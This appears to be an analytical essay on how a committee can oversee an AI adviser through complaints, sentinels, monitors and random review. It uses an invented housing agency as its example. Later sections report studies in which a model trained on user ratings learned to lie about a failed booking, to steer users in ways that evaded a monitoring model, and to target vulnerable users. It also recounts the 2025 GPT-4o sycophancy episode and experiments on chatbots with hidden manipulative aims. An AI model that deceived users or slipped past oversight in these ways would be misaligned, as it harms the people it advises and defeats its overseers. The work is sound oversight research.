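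Four conditions help the overseer learn from the message: an expected penalty for lying, costly action, similar preferences and the possibility of verification. Usually none is necessary or sufficient alone, but if all four are absent, the message is worthless.

A penalty for lying works by making some lies unprofitable. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, give an example in which lying always costs $10. The informed party receives $11 if the overseer keeps the status quo, $19 if the overseer accepts proposal X and $24 if the overseer accepts proposal Y. If both proposals would hurt the overseer, lying to get X accepted gains the informed party $8, less than the penalty, while lying to get Y accepted gains $13. An overseer who is told that a proposal is "better" than the status quo can therefore rule out X, but the proposal could still be Y.

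Costly action shows how much someone has at stake. If making a proposal costs $100, whoever makes it must expect to gain at least $100, so the overseer can infer that the change is not trivial, though it could still be a large change for the worse. A party who wants the same outcome as the overseer has no motive to lie. Verification sometimes gives the overseer the truth directly, and the prospect of a check discourages lies.

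The numerical example in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* also applies to the invented housing agency. Suppose an AI adviser's strictness runs from 0 (recommend almost every grant) to 1 (recommend almost none). The committee wants 0.5, and the present version is at 0.2. The supplier proposes an update that is at 0.1, but as far as the committee knows, it could be anywhere on the scale. A random point is on average 0.25 away from 0.5, while the present version is 0.3 away, so the committee accepts the update and ends up 0.4 away from its target.

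Now suppose a builders' association has tested the update. Builders profit from grants, so the association would like strictness to be 0.1, but the committee thinks there is an 80% chance that the association wants 0.5. The association says "better", and the committee believes it and accepts the update. Lying has moved the outcome 0.1 closer to what the association wants. If the expected penalty is also 0.1, for instance because *t* is 0.2 and *v* is 50%, the association gains nothing by lying. In the model, people then tell the truth, so the association says "worse" and the committee keeps the present version.

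The committee has avoided a bad update without inspecting it, though its adviser is still 0.3 away from what the committee wants. The result also depends heavily on the verifier. If *v* fell to 25%, the expected penalty would be 0.05 and lying would again be worthwhile.

### Can the AI monitor be the verifier?

The agency's AI monitor would be convenient for verifying complaints, because it has already read the file and costs very little to run again. But it is less reliable than the verifier in the model, which always reveals the truth when it appears. The monitor catches 90% of most kinds of error but only 5% of misread property deeds.

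Suppose 100 applicants correctly complain about ordinary errors and another 100 correctly complain about misread deeds. The monitor would support 90 of the first group and 5 of the second. If the committee relied on the monitor, it would write to 95 people with misread deeds to tell them that their complaints were mistaken. If it also penalised complaints that the monitor contradicted, it would punish people whose complaints were correct, and others with old deeds would learn not to complain.

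The monitor can therefore verify a complaint only if the agency has tested the monitor on that kind of error and found that its mistakes are independent of the adviser's. To verify other complaints, the agency needs a person or a separate record, such as the land registry's. Even an independent monitor will sometimes be wrong, so a person should confirm that a complaint was dishonest before anyone is penalized for it.

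Fining applicants would be a poor idea anyway, because people who are unsure of their case would be afraid to complain. Lupia and McCubbins point out that a penalty need not be large or certain, as long as a liar can be caught, somebody is likely to act on it, and that action hurts the liar. For a group that complains often, losing the committee's trust may be penalty enough. Lobbyists who mislead a member of Congress, for example, risk losing their scarce access to that member.

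Bawn interprets this as a difference between organised and unorganised interests. An organised group has the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to protect, while an unorganised one has no reputation and must make an effort to find out what is going on. Most applicants for a housing grant will complain at most once. The committee can't judge them by their record, so it has to judge the evidence they send.

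### When complaints cost almost nothing to write

AI has made complaints much easier to write, so the committee learns less from receiving one, especially when little is at stake. Suppose writing a complaint takes four hours of a person's time, worth $100, and AI reduces the cost to $5. For someone refused an $8,000 repair grant, complaining used to be worthwhile if the chance of success was above 1.25%. The threshold is now about 0.06%. Almost anyone refused such a grant already had a reason to complain before AI, so the committee never learned much from the fact that they did. In a dispute over $200, the threshold falls from 50% to 2.5%, and the committee loses a useful signal.

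Complaint offices have become busier. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest it to people looking for help, which is separate from any effect of AI drafting their complaints. The office opened only 19% more inquiries, 492 compared with 415, so the number of inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to 14. The new complaints may have been weaker or outside the office's remit, or the staff may not have had time to open more inquiries.

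*Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to The Property Ombudsman in Britain rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. AI drafting is one suggested cause, but housing law also changed and people became more aware of their rights. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a council in Wales has also noticed more complaints about social services that were probably written with AI. Neither increase isolates the effect of AI drafting.

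*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes between AI agents sending more requests and making each request more complex. Limiting how many requests a person may send does little about complexity. Hospitals in England are receiving complaint letters that run to dozens of pages, with inaccurate legal arguments and invented information, according to HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints*. Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has responded to a surge of AI-compiled submissions by asking people to send something short and to the point.

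AI can also mislead people into making mistaken complaints. European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints* reports that some future pensioners in Belgium ask an AI tool about their pension, then get a different answer from the pension service, and complain because they doubt the service. Because these people are sincere, a penalty for lying would not prevent their complaints, but a quick check against the file or the rules would settle many of them.

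Complaints should not be difficult to write, because the effort puts off people who write badly as well as people with a bad case. In *AI in complaints* (2026), Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that clearer complaints help agencies too. It also lists signs that AI wrote a complaint, such as formal or legal language, a rigid structure and repeated phrases. A careful person with a template might write the same way, so an agency should not dismiss complaints on the basis of these signs.

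The housing agency could instead ask every complainant the same short questions: which decision the complaint is about, which statement or omission in the brief was mistaken, and which document shows the mistake. Complainants can still use AI to fill in the form, but a reviewer can check the answers in minutes. In the terms of the model, easier verification would make up for the information that costly action no longer provides.

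### Sentinels with something to gain

A sentinel is a person or group in a position to notice a harm and raise the alarm. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) models a sentinel who informs voters about an elected official, and compares three kinds. A neutral sentinel reports everything it knows. An interested party wants a particular policy whatever the facts are. A challenger wants the official's job, and so reports anything that makes the official look bad.

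If voters can't check the claims, they can learn only from the neutral sentinel, because the other two would make the same claims whether or not they were true. An interested party's silence can still be informative. Civil engineers always want more spending on roads and bridges, so if they don't complain about a bridge, it is probably in good condition. The housing committee could take some comfort if a builders' association had read a set of refusals and found nothing to criticise.

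Voters can believe bad news from any sentinel that has hard evidence, because they can check the evidence with almost no effort. But a biased sentinel can still choose which evidence to show. A builders' association would publicise wrongful refusals and keep quiet about wrongful approvals, which would push officials to approve doubtful applications, as complaints do in Prendergast's model. In the sentinel model, less competent officials always yield to such pressure when the only source of news is an interested party with hard evidence.

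With a challenger, they give way only if one kind of mistake is much easier to expose. Let *q* be the chance that the official's judgement is right, *π*₁ the chance that evidence about a refusal comes to light and *π*₀ the same chance for an approval. An official who thinks an applicant should be refused will approve the grant anyway if

π₁/π₀ > q/(1 − q)

If the official is right 70% of the time, the right-hand side is about 2.3, so the official gives way if evidence about refusals is three times as likely to come to light. Cameron and Gordon then let officials publish hard evidence of their own successes. When the sentinel is a challenger, this removes the distortion completely, because the challenger reveals all the bad news and the official reveals all the good news. When the sentinel is an interested party, some distortion can remain, since both may want to hide a mistake that favours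 the sentinel.

A sentinel can also lose the overseer's attention without saying anything false. Cameron and Gordon review studies of how the US Supreme Court supervises appeal courts, where three judges usually decide a case. Cross and Tiller argued in 1998 that a dissenting judge who shares the Supreme Court's views can alert it when the other two depart from its doctrine. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec found in 2014 that a judge with more extreme views than the Supreme Court will also dissent over small departures that the Court would rather leave alone. If this happens too often, the Court stops paying attention and misses the serious departures as well.

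Suppose a tenants' union sends the housing committee 1,000 accurate complaints, but only 50 concern mistakes that changed a decision. Reviewing them all at $50 each would cost $50,000. Reviewers recognise 80% of such mistakes, so they would confirm 40, at $1,250 per confirmed mistake. If the union sent only its best 100 complaints, including 40 of those 50, reviewing them would cost $5,000 and confirm 32 mistakes, at about $156 each. The committee can encourage the union to be selective by asking complainants to explain how the mistake could have changed the decision, and by telling the union what share of its complaints turned out to matter.

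### Telling people that AI advised, and showing them the brief

Applicants can't complain about a brief they don't know exists, so the agency first has to decide what to tell them. A sentence in the decision letter saying that AI helped would be easy to add, but it would give applicants nothing to check. A more useful letter would also list the documents the adviser relied on. The applicant who had sent a surveyor's letter would see at once that it was missing from the list.

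Article 26 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires organisations to inform people when they use certain high-risk AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about those people. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, which would probably cover the housing grant. However, the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, including ones that only perform a preparatory task. A supplier might claim this exemption for any adviser. The claim would be weak for a brief that ends in a recommendation and stronger for a plain summary, even though a summary can do just as much damage by leaving something out.

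Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision, even if a human official made it on an AI system's advice. But the agency could truthfully reply that an AI system summarised the file and the official refused the grant because the damage was minor. The applicant would still not know that the summary had left out the surveyor's letter.

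These rights were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits, so anyone relying on the Act needs to check the dates now in force. An agency can offer notice and explanations under its own rules without waiting for the law.

Besides giving applicants an explanation, the housing agency should let them read the brief alongside their file. If an applicant can say only that "the AI was unfair to me", a reviewer has almost nothing to check. With both documents, the applicant could point out that the brief calls the roof sound while page 14 of the file says it is unsafe, which a reviewer could check in two minutes. The agency would have to remove private information about neighbours and other third parties.

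Access will make more work for the agency, which will receive more complaints and have to defend more briefs. It may also lead staff to write the adviser's instructions so that it produces bland briefs that give applicants little to object to. Inspectors could watch for this by comparing briefs from before and after access was introduced.

### Who may complain

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. An AI adviser can write a badly wrong brief without breaking the Act, so Article 85 doesn't cover every serious error. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a new decision. An applicant who was refused a grant still needs a way to appeal to the agency or a court.

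American law shows how much the rules on standing matter. Lupia and McCubbins explain that citizens generally have to show damage to their own interests to bring a case in federal court. In *Allen v. Wright*, parents of black schoolchildren objected to tax exemptions for racially discriminatory private schools. They could not sue over the stigma, because nobody had personally denied their children equal treatment. Some statutes are more open, such as environmental laws that have let citizens challenge decisions on behalf of endangered species.

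A strict rule would fail badly for harms that show only in statistics, such as the roughly 400 grants lost to a slight regional bias in the earlier example. The agency should therefore accept complaints about patterns as well as individual cases, including complaints from organisations. It would have to give those organisations enough anonymised data to find a pattern.

These organisations can serve as expert sentinels, but the committee is unlikely to find one that shares its aims. Bawn points out that groups that gain or lose from regulation usually have more extreme preferences than the legislature or the agency, because legislators represent many interests and have to compromise. Choosing a group that seems like-minded is also risky when the committee can easily misjudge what the group wants.

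A better approach is to give the same data to groups that want opposite things. Lupia and McCubbins argue that an opponent eager to expose a false claim can do the verifier's job. A landlords' association and a tenants' union, for instance, could check each other's claims about the adviser. This works best on issues that matter to many informed groups, and less well when only one side is organised. Builders have a reason to expose wrongful refusals, but families further down the waiting list have no group to expose wrongful approvals. The committee could pay somebody to represent those families. Some US federal agencies have set up offices of consumers' counsel that help people pay the costs of challenging agency proposals.

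Rival suppliers may be the most useful sentinels. A company that wants to replace the present adviser is a challenger in Cameron and Gordon's sense, so it has as much reason to report wrongful approvals as wrongful refusals. The agency could give rivals a few thousand anonymised files and briefs each year and pay them for every error that a reviewer confirms. The present supplier could then submit evidence in its defence. However, a rival whose model shares the adviser's blind spots would miss the same errors.

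### Reports from staff

Unlike an applicant, who sees one brief, a caseworker may see hundreds and could notice that the adviser keeps dismissing leaking roofs. But caseworkers may fear for their jobs if their reports embarrass the agency. Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Ordinary bad advice may not be a breach, so the agency's own rules would need to protect people who report it.

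Protection makes individual reports somewhat less convincing. If someone risks their job by signing a report, that suggests they believe it. An anonymous author risks little by reporting and faces no penalty if the report is false. The extra reports that protection brings are probably worth this loss of credibility, provided that the form asks for the reference numbers of some affected briefs. Inspectors can then open the briefs and judge the claim without knowing who made it.

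All of this assumes that staff notice something wrong while using the adviser. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do, and whether a separate monitor can help them. Each of 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Of the chatbot's 28 replies, 10 were meant to contain manipulation, such as flattery, a biased comparison or an unrequested topic slipped into an answer. In one case, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

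Poonsiriwong and colleagues let participants flag any suspicious message by clicking an icon, but 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative ones. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them. None of the warnings or briefings the researchers tried significantly increased flagging.

One kind of warning did change what people chose.

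| Help from the monitor | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning improved participants' choices significantly compared with no help. Half of the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received this warning. Requiring a written reply brought no detectable benefit, contrary to the researchers' prediction. However, with 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two warnings.

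This is encouraging for the official who reads the brief, but an overseer may still receive few reports, because people can resist bad advice without recognising or reporting it. If the housing agency showed officials such warnings, it should log them automatically rather than rely on officials to pass them on.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitor caught about 87% of the planted manipulation but also flagged about 23% of the other replies. Going by the script, a third of its warnings were false. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the replies meant to be clean, so most of those warnings really were false. A monitor with the same rates would flag about 870 of the agency's 1,000 bad briefs and 22,400 of its 99,000 sound ones. Only about one warning in 27 would be right, and officials would probably soon dismiss them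 all. The measure of success covers only steered suggestions, so it doesn't show whether false alarms made people reject good advice.

More detailed warnings had a larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The study's 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, one group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a label that participants could open to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

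Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without labels, they moved 15.3 points towards what the chatbot wanted them to believe. With labels, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They confronted the chatbot about its motives in under 5% of their messages. Because the comparison group saw no warning, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the detailed labels from that of simply learning that the chatbot might be manipulative.

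The labels were also much better than an agency could expect to produce. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took the labels from that plan. When two of Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. The housing agency's adviser doesn't write such a plan. The nearest substitute is its reasoning, which may leave out the motive.

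## Finding what both the monitor and the complaints miss

Complaints would help the committee most if they exposed the bad briefs that the invented agency's monitor clears, which number 440 out of every 1,000. In the chain from harm to alarm, 20% of the people harmed notice, and 7.5% of those raise an alarm that somebody takes seriously, so 1,000 bad briefs produce 15 alarms. If applicants noticed every kind of error equally often, six or seven of those alarms would concern briefs the monitor missed.

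But a misread deed may be as hard for an applicant to spot as for the monitor. Suppose people notice only 2% of these errors but still 20% of the others. The table shows what the agency could expect in an average year.

| Type of error | Bad briefs | Flagged by the monitor | Alarms | Alarms about flagged briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread deed | 400 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Other | 600 | 540 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
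| All | 1,000 | 560 | 9.6 | 8.13 |

The committee now receives about 10 alarms, and only about 1.5 of them concern the 440 briefs the monitor missed. The rest concern problems the patrol had already found. Misread deeds spoil 400 briefs a year but cause less than one alarm.

### How one weakness can disable both

The 2% figure is invented, but a weakness that misleads a monitor could also prevent complaints in several ways. Researchers have tested some of the steps involved, and the others are inferred.

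An applicant who is refused may ask a chatbot whether the decision makes sense. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16%) had used a chatbot for help with it. They asked it to explain legal language, check what their lawyers were doing and draft complaints. Most people choose from a few products. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March, 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 21% had used Gemini, compared with 3% for Claude. The applicant's chatbot may therefore run on a model closely related to the agency's adviser.

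The claim that the chatbot would then repeat the adviser's mistake is an inference, because the studies of correlated errors used test questions rather than refusal letters. The effect would also be small at present. If 16% of applicants consulted a chatbot, and it wrongly reassured 95% of its users who would otherwise have noticed a misread deed, the share of applicants who noticed would fall from 20% to 17%. If 90% consulted one, the share would fall to about 3%. JUSTICE found that just 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. If only 2% of applicants noticed, the main reason would have to be that deeds are hard for anyone to read.

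Chatbots could also widen the gap between types of error by helping people notice the errors that models recognise. If applicants came to notice 30% of ordinary errors, the agency would receive about 14 alarms a year instead of 10. None of the extra alarms would concern deeds, but the committee would probably think its complaint system was improving.

Flattery complicates this further. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. A chatbot like that would reassure an applicant who thought the refusal was fair and encourage one who thought it was unfair. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) warns that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers. If applicants' chatbots behave in these ways, complaints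 would depend more on what applicants already suspected than on what was wrong with the brief.

Similar models may also sort the complaints, and some offices already use AI for this. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement*, AI at the Australian office writes a short summary of each complaint, which staff use to choose a caseworker and pick out urgent cases. Staff never use the summary to decide what to do about a complaint. EWOSA, an energy and water ombudsman in Australia, uses AI earlier. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, the AI asks people follow-up questions and suggests clearer wording while they fill in the complaint form.

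As complaints become longer and more numerous, more offices will have reason to want summaries and will probably do the same. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected 84 potential cases of AI-driven surges in requests to governments, from 11 jurisdictions. They expect governments to respond with fees and other barriers rather than extra capacity, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman (2026), in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*, warns that AI can make a complaint too complex and stress insignificant details.

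The claim that sorting would hide a shared blind spot is again an inference. In the housing agency, a model that misreads old deeds could summarise a correct complaint about a deed as a misunderstanding and give it low priority. A rule that AI never decides complaints would not prevent this, because a complaint at the bottom of a long queue may wait until the family has paid for the roof. The sorting model might also favour the wrong complaints. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes research in which models were more likely to give way to detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong.

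Even when a complaint reaches a person, that person may wrongly dismiss it because the monitor cleared the brief. Suppose half of all complaints about deeds are right. A reviewer who trusts the monitor's tested rates (it flags 90% of bad briefs and 2% of sound ones) would calculate that a complaint about a cleared brief has only a 9% chance of being right. But the monitor flags just 5% of misread deeds, so the real chance is 49%. The reviewer would dismiss these complaints because of a verdict that carries almost no information. How much weight reviewers actually give to such verdicts is a guess.

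The evidence is thinnest for the idea that sentinels relax because a patrol exists. A tenants' union with two volunteers might sensibly stop reading refusals once it hears that a monitor checks every brief. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), based on the rollout of an AI tool across the British government, gives a similar hypothetical example. A hiring manager called Sarah accepts an AI's scores partly because she assumes her employer would not provide an unreliable tool. Sarah is plausible, but she is invented and, unlike the union, works inside the organisation.

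A low number of complaints doesn't prove that there are few problems either. Regulation Tomorrow reports that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. Firms may be using AI well, or customers may not know that firms are using it.

### An adviser that learns to avoid complaints

There is much stronger evidence that an adviser trained on approval can learn to avoid complaints without giving better advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the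 booking had succeeded.

The researchers then added a kind of patrol, in which a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. The lies stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This behaviour escaped both the user and the monitor, because a user who changes their mind about a trip has nothing to complain about, and AI judges can fail to recognise this kind of steering.

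In another setting, users asked for support with a personal problem, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while treating the others properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. An AI housing adviser that slanted its briefs for 2% of officials could also pass such tests.

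Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the support setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the test scores, which would have made the model look safer than it was. Williams and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good, which might reassure an inspector who relied on that reasoning.

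The users were simulated and the models are small and old, although the same thing happened with larger Gemma-2 models. The experiment does show that five things can happen together: users can't see the failure, they rate honest answers lower, the model is trained on those ratings, a filter catches the crude version of the failure, and a subtler version survives. Developers have also trained real products on such ratings, and in April 2025 one developer had to withdraw the result.

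### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its main account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

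Before its release, the update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and ratings from a small number of users who tried it suggested that they liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurement to support that impression. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

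Users raised the alarm, and the most vocal complained immediately about unearned praise, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

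The accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, good ratings outweighed a human warning, which is the closest real example of a clean report making a complaint less credible.

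The episode is good evidence for alarms in one respect, because outsiders took about two days to expose a fault that the company's tests and ratings had missed. But they had advantages that housing applicants lack. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could publish its replies, and many of them had used the previous version a few days earlier and could tell that it had changed. An applicant sees one letter and has none from an earlier adviser to compare it with.

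Patrols may still be able to find flattery, despite this episode. OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The expert testers, a small human patrol, sensed the problem before any member of the public complained. OpenAI has since promised to let judgments like theirs block a release even when user ratings look good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

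OpenAI restored the version from late March, which was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Users had raised the alarm about a sudden change, and reversing it quietened them without removing the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025.

An earlier signal had looked like praise. In March, people wrote to Altman about incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress. Later in the year, the company analysed a statistical sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.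 The sample can't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, but the company had no estimate of how many users showed such signs from either the complaints or its earlier searches.

OpenAI also began to patrol for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In a random sample of real responses, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Sampling real traffic was a good way to check. However, if OpenAI used a similar score for both the reward and the measurement, some of the remaining flattery may be of a kind the scorer doesn't detect.

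An overseer who relied on complaints alone would have concluded in April that ChatGPT flattered people too much, and in August that it flattered them too little. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, some paying users complained that they preferred the old model's warmth, and OpenAI brought it back. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT the following January, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found a similar division. About 9% of the discussions it analysed raised serious concerns about flattery, while others expressed appreciation.

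### Why counting the overlap misleads

An agency with two ways of finding errors may try to estimate how many both have missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. If the patrol and the complaints find errors independently, the patrol should have found the same share of the briefs people complained about as of all bad briefs. This gives

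total errors = (found by patrol × found by alarm) ÷ found by both

The formula works if people have a 20% chance of noticing each error. The agency then has 15 alarms, 8.4 of them about briefs the monitor flagged, and 560 × 15 ÷ 8.4 is exactly 1,000.

With the figures in the table at the start, the estimate is 560 × 9.6 ÷ 8.13, or about 660 bad briefs. The committee would think the monitor had missed 100 bad briefs when it had missed 440. The estimate is too low because the alarms come almost entirely from the kinds of error that the monitor is good at finding. About 85% of the alarms concern briefs that the monitor flagged, so it seems to catch 85% of errors, although it catches only 56%.

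More generally, let *p* be the monitor's chance of flagging a given bad brief and *a* the chance that the brief causes an alarm. The formula then gives, on average figures,

estimate = true total × p̄ā ÷ (p̄ā + cov(p, a))

where p̄ and ā are the averages over all bad briefs. If the errors that are easy for the monitor are also easy for applicants, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. It can also be too high. If applicants noticed 20% of misread deeds and only 2% of other errors, the same formula would give about 3,500.

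Using only the flags that reviewers confirm doesn't help. If reviewers recognise 80% of the errors of each type, the 80% appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Correcting briefs before the official decides creates a different problem. It prevents harm that people would have complained about, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises for a reason unrelated to missed errors.

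A small number of alarms makes the estimate even less reliable. With 10 alarms, the estimate is 800 if the monitor had flagged seven of the briefs concerned, 700 if it had flagged eight, and 622 if nine.

The proper correction is to apply the formula to each type of error separately. For deeds it gives 20 × 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = 400, which is correct. But at 0.03 a year, the agency would see a misread deed found by both methods about once in 33 years. The committee would also have to know that deeds were a separate type, which is what it is trying to find out.

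### Reading briefs that the monitor cleared

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of cleared briefs against the source files. The monitor flags 560 bad briefs and 1,980 sound ones, which leaves 97,460 cleared briefs, 440 of them bad. If reviewers recognise 80% of bad briefs of every type, and so don't share the blind spot, they have a 0.36% chance of finding an error in each cleared brief they open.

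| Cleared briefs read | Cost at $50 each | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $15,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 600 | $30,000 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | 7.2 | 0.07% |

A review of 300 would find nothing in about one year out of three. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with up to about 1,200 missed errors, though a committee could easily take it for good news. Finding nothing in 1,000 would still be compatible with up to about 365.

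At nearly $14,000 per error found, this is a very expensive way to correct briefs. It is useful because it shows what kind of error the patrol misses. On average, three of the 3.6 errors in a review of 1,000 would involve deeds, which should be enough to prompt someone to look at deeds in general. The agency could then send cases involving deeds to reviewers at a much lower cost per error.

The same review gives only a rough count of missed briefs. If reviewers found four errors, the best estimate would be about 490, but anything from 130 to 1,250 would be plausible. Estimating the number to within about a quarter would require reading around 17,000 cleared briefs, at a cost of $850,000. Few agencies would pay that, and the housing agency can do something about deeds without knowing whether it missed 400 briefs or 500.

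Reviewers who know that the monitor has cleared a brief may read it less carefully. The agency can avoid this by mixing the cleared briefs into the queue of 2,540 flagged ones and hiding the monitor's verdicts. Government Communications adds that reviewers need relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to challenge what they read. The toolkit's developers also analysed random samples of what people typed into their own AI tool and learned how staff were using it. An inspectorate could sample officials' requests as well as finished briefs.

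If reviewers recognised only 20% of misread deeds, a review of 1,000 would have a 28% chance of finding nothing, instead of 3%. There are reasons to doubt human reviewers in general. Government Communications cites research on judges who reviewed algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90% of the judges' overrides increased bias. When OpenAI compared human fact-checkers with an AI grader, the two agreed on 75% of claims, and the company judged that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly. An agency should therefore measure what share of misread deeds its own reviewers recognise, rather than assume 80%.

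### Planting errors

The committee can test its reviewers by planting briefs with known errors among those they read. Suppose experienced caseworkers prepare 100 invented files and briefs, half with a misread deed and half with some other error. At $100 each to prepare and $50 each to review, the test would cost $15,000. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50 other errors but only 10 of the 50 misread deeds, the committee would know that its random review was much weaker than it looked. Because the files are invented, no family receives a decision based on a planted error.

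Planted errors can test the complaint channel too. Staff could submit 50 complaints about invented briefs, some with a correct point about a deed, and see which ones the sorting model ranks lowest. This would let the agency check one of the inferences above against data. Complaint handlers should know that such tests happen, but not which complaints are tests, and the tests should be few enough not to delay real applicants.

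People can plant only errors they have thought of, which was also a weakness of the agency's original test of its monitor. Planting is best for checking whether the system catches a known kind of error, and the random review should keep supplying new kinds.

To test for flattery, the agency can plant a preference instead of an error. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) looks for cases in which a model reverses its opinion after learning only that the user prefers the opposite. In the paper's example, a model consistently says that cleaning up after pets is good, then tells a user who dislikes that answer that it is bad. The agency could likewise rerun requests about the same application, stating opposite preferences. Nobody has to know the right decision to see that the recommendation has reversed. The test requires little beyond the computing, but it won't reveal a mistake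 that the adviser makes for every official.

### Following outcomes and deciding some cases without AI

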